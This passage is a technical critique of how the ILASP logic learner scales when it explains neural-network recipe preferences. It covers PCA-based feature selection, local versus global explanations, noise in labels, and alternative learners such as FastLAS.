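With 15 features, a power law with an exponent of about 3.2 comes within 3% of the measured time, so doubling the number of comparisons would multiply the time by about nine. With all features, neither the power law nor the exponential fits, but the power law is closer. It is too low by a factor of three, and the exponential is too low by a factor of eight.

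Three averages are weak evidence for any curve. Each covers ten networks, so one slow search can dominate it, and the paper gives no medians or ranges. In 2022, Fossemò and colleagues reported 8.2 seconds for a set-up that took 25.0 seconds in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much the times can vary. If any average can be off by a factor of three, the times with 15 features could still grow exponentially. With the same error, the times with all features could still follow a power law, but an exponential would still fit them poorly.

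The predicted learning time for larger samples depends heavily on the choice of curve. According to the sample-size formula, about 380 comparisons would guarantee at least 90% fidelity if some theory matched the network exactly. With 15 features, ILASP would need about 18 hours for a sample of that size under the power law and 36 days under the exponential.

Learning time may have grown more slowly because the theories stopped getting longer. With all features, they averaged 3.5 constraints for 45 comparisons and 5.0 for both larger samples, probably because their length was capped. Until theories reach the cap, a larger sample makes longer theories worthwhile and gives ILASP more comparisons to check, but after that it only adds comparisons. Even trying every theory of up to five constraints would take time proportional to the number of comparisons, so learning time doesn't have to grow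 exponentially with that number.

Raising the limits on the theories is more likely to make learning time grow explosively. Using 15 features, Fossemò and colleagues raised `#maxp`, the number of priority levels, from 1 to 5, and they describe the rise in time as exponential too. Five levels allow five times as many constraints as one level, and so about 3,000 times as many theories of five constraints. The number of these theories grows as the fifth power of the number of levels, which is hard to distinguish from exponential growth between 1 and 5 levels. The researchers considered 4 levels the best compromise but used 5 to get more complex theories. In 2022 they had timed runs on one person's network while raising `#maxp` and `#maxv`, the limit on variables, together, so those times don't show the effect of either setting alone.

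### Dropping features before learning

Fossemò and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) in two ways to cut learning time. PCA replaces the original features with components, each a weighted sum of all the features. The weights are called loadings. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from recipe to recipe, and each later component varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

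The first method, indirect PCA, uses the components only to choose among the original features:

1. Run PCA on the recipes and take the first $n$ components.
2. For each component $j$, compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the absolute loadings.
3. Keep feature $i$ if $|w_{ij}| \ge \mu_j + 2\sigma_j$ for at least one of the $n$ components, where $w_{ij}$ is its loading.
4. Run ILASP on the features that remain, with their original meanings.

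About 5% of the features pass the threshold for any one component. The first eight components account for 49% of the variation between recipes and keep 15 of the 48 features. The first 17 components account for 76% of the variation and keep 34 features.

These numbers don't fit the language bias in the paper's appendix, which has only 24 features including the category, so ILASP can't have received 34. The researchers may have selected among the 36 detailed ingredient classes and then merged the selected ones into the 12 broader groups. In that case ILASP had fewer features than the paper states, and the size of the rule space can't be calculated from the published description.

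Indirect PCA saved the most time on the largest sample, cutting the average learning time from 22,211 seconds to 12,106 with 17 components and to 6,802 with eight. Fidelity rose in every case, but by at most 2.0 percentage points, which could be chance. The theories were about as long as before and still used ordinary features such as meat and stewing, so they were no harder to read. Agreement with people's stated tastes ranged from 2 points lower to 12 points higher.

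However, indirect PCA selects features without using the network's answers. The researchers first standardised the features to have equal variance, so the leading components give the largest loadings to features that vary together, as meat, cost and cooking time might. A feature unrelated to the others, such as mushrooms, could have small loadings on all of these components. Indirect PCA would then drop it even if the network ranked recipes mainly by their mushrooms. A more relevant method would be to change one feature at a time and record how often the network's answer changes, which would need only some extra queries.

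### Learning from the components

The second method, direct PCA, gives ILASP the components themselves. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the value of the first 5, 10, 15 or 20 components for each recipe.
2. Let ILASP learn constraints on them, such as `:~ value(pc0, V). [V@1]`, which penalises the first component.
3. Translate each component in the finished theory into the few original features with the largest absolute loadings.

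Direct PCA cut the time from hours to a minute or less. The table shows the results for 190 comparisons.

| Input to ILASP | Time | Fidelity | Constraints per theory | Agreement with stated tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 22,211 s | 64.95% | 5.0 | 65.78% |
| Features from 17 components | 12,106 s | 65.59% | 5.0 | 65.65% |
| Features from 8 components | 6,802 s | 65.78% | 5.0 | 63.56% |
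| 20 components | 60 s | 65.71% | 1.9 | 63.68% |
| 15 components | 50 s | 66.92% | 1.9 | 58.98% |
| 10 components | 25 s | 69.33% | 1.8 | 59.49% |
| 5 components | 9 s | 67.17% | 1.6 | 52.13% |

The time also grew much more slowly. With ten components, it was 4.5 seconds for 45 comparisons, 12.8 for 105 and 25.0 for 190. For each of the four versions, a power law through the first and last times has an exponent between 1.1 and 1.4, where 1 would mean linear growth.

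Fossemò and colleagues attribute the speedup to the new coordinates, which they consider a simpler space to search. They argue that the number of features can't explain it, because ILASP was over 100 times faster with 20 components than with 15 original features. But the size of the rule space depends on more than the number of features. Fifteen numeric features that can each be combined with a category allow 1,850 constraints, while 20 components without categories allow only 400. The paper doesn't specify whether ILASP could still use categories in the direct runs.

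The short theories suggest another reason. Many recipes have the same value for an original feature. Most dishes involve no stewing, for example. A component combines all the features, so two recipes rarely have the same value for it unless the values are rounded coarsely. A single constraint on a component can therefore decide most comparisons, leaving few for constraints at lower priority levels. Longer theories then offer less improvement, and ILASP can probably rule them out sooner.

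Direct PCA had a mixed effect on fidelity, changing it by between −1.4 and +4.4 points across the three sample sizes compared with using all features. One possible reason for the gains is that direct PCA describes recipes in terms closer to the networks' inputs. The researchers had trained the networks on 17 principal components per recipe, computed from the detailed ingredient classes.

By the earlier argument about recall, giving every pair the same label in the run with 20 components would match the networks on at least about 63.5% of the test pairs. The best direct result for 190 comparisons is therefore at most about 6 percentage points better than a constant answer, which takes no time to learn.

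The fidelity scores also measure the theories about components, not the translated rules that people read. Suppose a component gives meat a loading of 0.6, seven other features 0.3 each and the rest almost nothing. Only meat passes the threshold, so a constraint that penalises this component is translated as "this person dislikes meat". Suppose also that one recipe has one unit more meat, and another has half a unit more of each of the seven other features. The meat adds 0.6 to the first recipe's penalty, and the other features add 1.05 to the second's. The learned theory therefore ranks the recipe with more meat higher, and the translated rule reverses that order.

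Survey participants did not rate principal components, so the score for stated tastes must somehow rely on translated features. For 190 comparisons, its precision fell from 45% with all features to between 25% and 31% with direct PCA. The translation may have caused this drop, but so may the shortness of the theories. Applying the translated rules to the same 105 test pairs would measure their fidelity directly and take almost no computation. This check is worthwhile because the translations of the traffic-light program contained errors.

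Fossemò and colleagues propose combining the two methods. ILASP would first learn a theory from the components, and the researchers would keep only the original features that load heavily on the components in that theory. A second run would produce a theory about those features, so it would need no translation. Direct PCA is also fast enough to allow much larger samples. If the trend for ten components continued, learning from 1,900 comparisons would take about seven minutes.

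### One global search or many local ones

A local explanation needs a new search for every comparison. The table shows the average time for one search with the 15 features from indirect PCA. ILASP learned each theory from noisy copies of the comparison.

| Size of the noise | 45 copies | 105 copies | 190 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 s | 960 s | too slow to complete |
| 0.1 | 46 s | 192 s | 402 s |
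| 0.01 | 4.6 s | 4.5 s | 7.8 s |
| 0.001 | 4.3 s | 3.9 s | 1,102 s |

Learning time depends on the noise as well as the sample size. With noise of 0.01, most copies get the same label, one short constraint fits them, and increasing the sample from 45 to 105 copies doesn't change the time. With noise of 1, the labels are more varied, and the same increase multiplies the time by almost 13.

Fossemò and colleagues treat the 1,102 seconds in the last row as an outlier with no apparent cause. The average covers about 1,000 searches that would normally take a few seconds each, so the excess adds up to about 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days. Ten searches that each got stuck for 30 hours would produce it. A median would have shown how long a typical search takes. A few very long searches could distort the global averages even more, since each covers only ten searches.

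For 190 copies and noise of 0.1, the researchers calculate that explaining all 105 test comparisons separately would take 42,170 seconds, or about 402 seconds each. One global theory takes 6,802 seconds and applies to every pair, so local explanations are faster for up to 16 comparisons. But 190 copies is a poor choice, because 105 copies gave slightly higher fidelity (86.09% against 84.40%) in less than half the time. Using 105 copies would reduce the total for all 105 comparisons to about 20,200 seconds. Local searches are also independent, so several processors can share them.

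The better option depends on the purpose. It takes about three minutes to explain why the network preferred one dish to another. Explaining all 4,950 pairs of the 100 recipes that way would take 11 days on one processor and produce 4,950 separate theories.

Dropping features saved little time in the local runs. With 105 copies and noise of 0.1, a search took 216 seconds with all features and 192 with the features from eight components. Dropping them affected fidelity more, raising it from 79.89% to 86.09%. With the features from 17 components, fidelity was 94.18%. Fossemò and colleagues think that removing minor features helps ILASP find the ones that matter locally. If so, the eight-component selection probably also removes some features that the networks use.

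### Learning from people's own answers

ILASP took far longer to learn from the survey answers than from the networks' predictions. With 157 comparisons per person and the features from eight components, it averaged 155,306 seconds, or 43 hours. The power law fitted to the network runs predicts about one hour for that many comparisons.

One explanation is that the network smooths its training data. A person's labels can contain contradictions and accidents of the survey, some of which may not appear in the network's predictions. A good theory lets the solver discard most of the others quickly when the answers are regular, but with irregular answers many theories have nearly the same score, and ILASP must examine more of them before it can prove that one is optimal.

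But the recipe study doesn't establish this explanation. The 2022 paper reports 7,123 seconds for 190 network answers and 10,855 seconds for a similar run on people's answers, though it doesn't give the number of training comparisons for the second run. The slowdown was about 1.5-fold in 2022 and more than 40-fold in 2026. A single extreme case could account for the difference. If the searches for nine of the ten people had each taken the 2022 average, the tenth would have had to run for 17 days.

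Irregular labels alone also don't make learning slow. With direct PCA, ILASP learned from the same survey answers in 6 to 59 seconds, about as fast as from the networks' predictions. People's answers were no harder to predict either. ILASP's accuracy on them was 77.52%, compared with a fidelity of 65.78% for 190 network answers, although the survey test is easier because it reuses the same 21 recipes.

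*Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) provides better evidence from experiments with deliberately mislabelled examples. ILASP had to learn when a graph contains a route that visits every node once and returns to its start. The rule space had 104 rules, and the times are in seconds.

| Examples | ILASP2i | ILASP3 | ILASP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, all correct | 3.1 | 64.1 | 2.6 |
| 60, with 5% mislabelled | 237.1 | 35.7 | 5.8 |
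| 120, with 5% mislabelled | over 1,800 | 68.3 | 21.6 |
| 180, with 5% mislabelled | over 1,800 | 63.0 | 43.6 |

The ILASP4 column shows the faster of two variants. ILASP2i took 77 times as long on 60 examples with a few errors as on 200 correct ones. ILASP4 took 17 times as long in the last row as in the first, but it finished every task in under a minute. In the noisy tasks, ILASP could leave examples uncovered at a penalty, which may explain part of the slowdown.

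Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* that ILP's solutions are very sensitive to noise. In these experiments, noise mainly made learning slower. Even with 20% of the examples mislabelled, the learned definitions were well over 90% accurate once there were enough examples. Each setting had 50 repetitions with new random graphs, so one unlucky sample could not have determined the result, whereas in the recipe study it could have.

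Neither recipe paper names the version of ILASP it used. In both papers, every comparison carried a penalty, whether the label came from a network or a person, and ILASP2i is slow when examples carry penalties. If the researchers used ILASP2i, a newer version might cut the learning time from hours to minutes. If they used ILASP3, moving to ILASP4 would probably help little, because both versions derive the same conditions from each example when a task has only weak constraints and one answer set per item.

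### A larger rule space or more comparisons?

ILASP can learn weak constraints in seconds when the rule space is small. In a benchmark on a user's journey preferences from *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, with 200 comparisons and 117 candidate rules, every version from ILASP2i onwards finished in under 3 seconds. Learning from 190 comparisons of recipes took more than 7,000 times as long. The recipe task had up to 24 times as many candidate constraints, and unlike the journey examples, the networks' answers did not exactly fit any short theory.

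Other benchmarks there varied the difficulty of the items. In one, ILASP learned an academic's preferences about interview timetables from 200 orderings, with 180 candidate rules. Extending the timetable from three days to five raised ILASP2i's learning time from 10.1 to 53.8 seconds, but ILASP4's only from 4.3 to 6.8 seconds.

Even ILASP4 can fail when the rule space is larger, as *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) illustrates. The paper compares ILASP4 with a specialised learner, ILSMmin, on 440 tasks, most of them based on models of how genes regulate each other. The names of the three datasets suggest that the tasks had 6, 15 and 40 variables.

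| Dataset | Tasks | Time limit | Completed by ILASP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med (6) | 100 | 600 s | 100 |
| Ara (15) | 100 | 600 s | 5 |
| Tce (40) | 240 | 180 s | 0 |

On the second dataset, ILASP4 ran out of time on 62 tasks and out of memory on 33. This may be because it lists every rule first, and each extra variable triples the number of possible combinations of conditions. Six variables allow 729 combinations, 15 allow 14 million and 40 allow $10^{19}$. ILSMmin solved the 33 tasks on which ILASP4 ran out of memory.

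### What could replace ILASP?

FastLAS is the natural system to try because it avoids listing the whole rule space. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) shows the difference on a tiny task about birds, for which ILASP lists ten candidate rules and FastLAS keeps one. On a surveillance video benchmark with tens of thousands of examples, FastLAS learns 13 rules about when two people start and stop meeting. Each run produces the same number of rules, but the rules can differ because several score equally. Anyone who uses such rules as an explanation should therefore check whether another run gives a different one.

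FastLAS still can't learn from orderings. D'Asaro, who also co-wrote the recipe study, suggests asking which items a person likes instead of which of two items they prefer. In the tutorial's example, FastLAS uses six pieces of sushi to learn that someone likes seafood with an oiliness of at least 3. This rule can't rank two pieces the person likes, so it leaves out much of what a preference network predicts.

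One could keep the comparisons by making each pair a single example. The background knowledge would state, for each feature, whether the first recipe has more than the second, less or the same amount. The theory from the opening section, which penalises stewing and then rewards vegetables, becomes

```
first :- less(stewing).
first :- same(stewing), more(vegetables).
```

where `first` means that the network prefers the first recipe. FastLAS could learn rules of this form, and so could Popper and the greedy learners FOLD-R++ and FOLD-SE. Fossemò and colleagues timed only ILASP on the recipes, so how much time any of these would save is an open question.

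The rules would be longer than weak constraints. Each priority level needs a rule that also requires ties on all the levels above it, so a theory with five levels becomes five rules with 15 conditions in total. Two constraints on the same level are harder to translate because their penalties add up. A reader would see the trade-off between them only if the background knowledge included the relevant sums.

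Such rules, like a decision tree over pairs, don't guarantee a consistent ranking, so they could reproduce a network's own inconsistencies. With a suitable predicate, they could also treat a small difference in meat as a tie and so match some of the "uncertain" answers that weak constraints miss.
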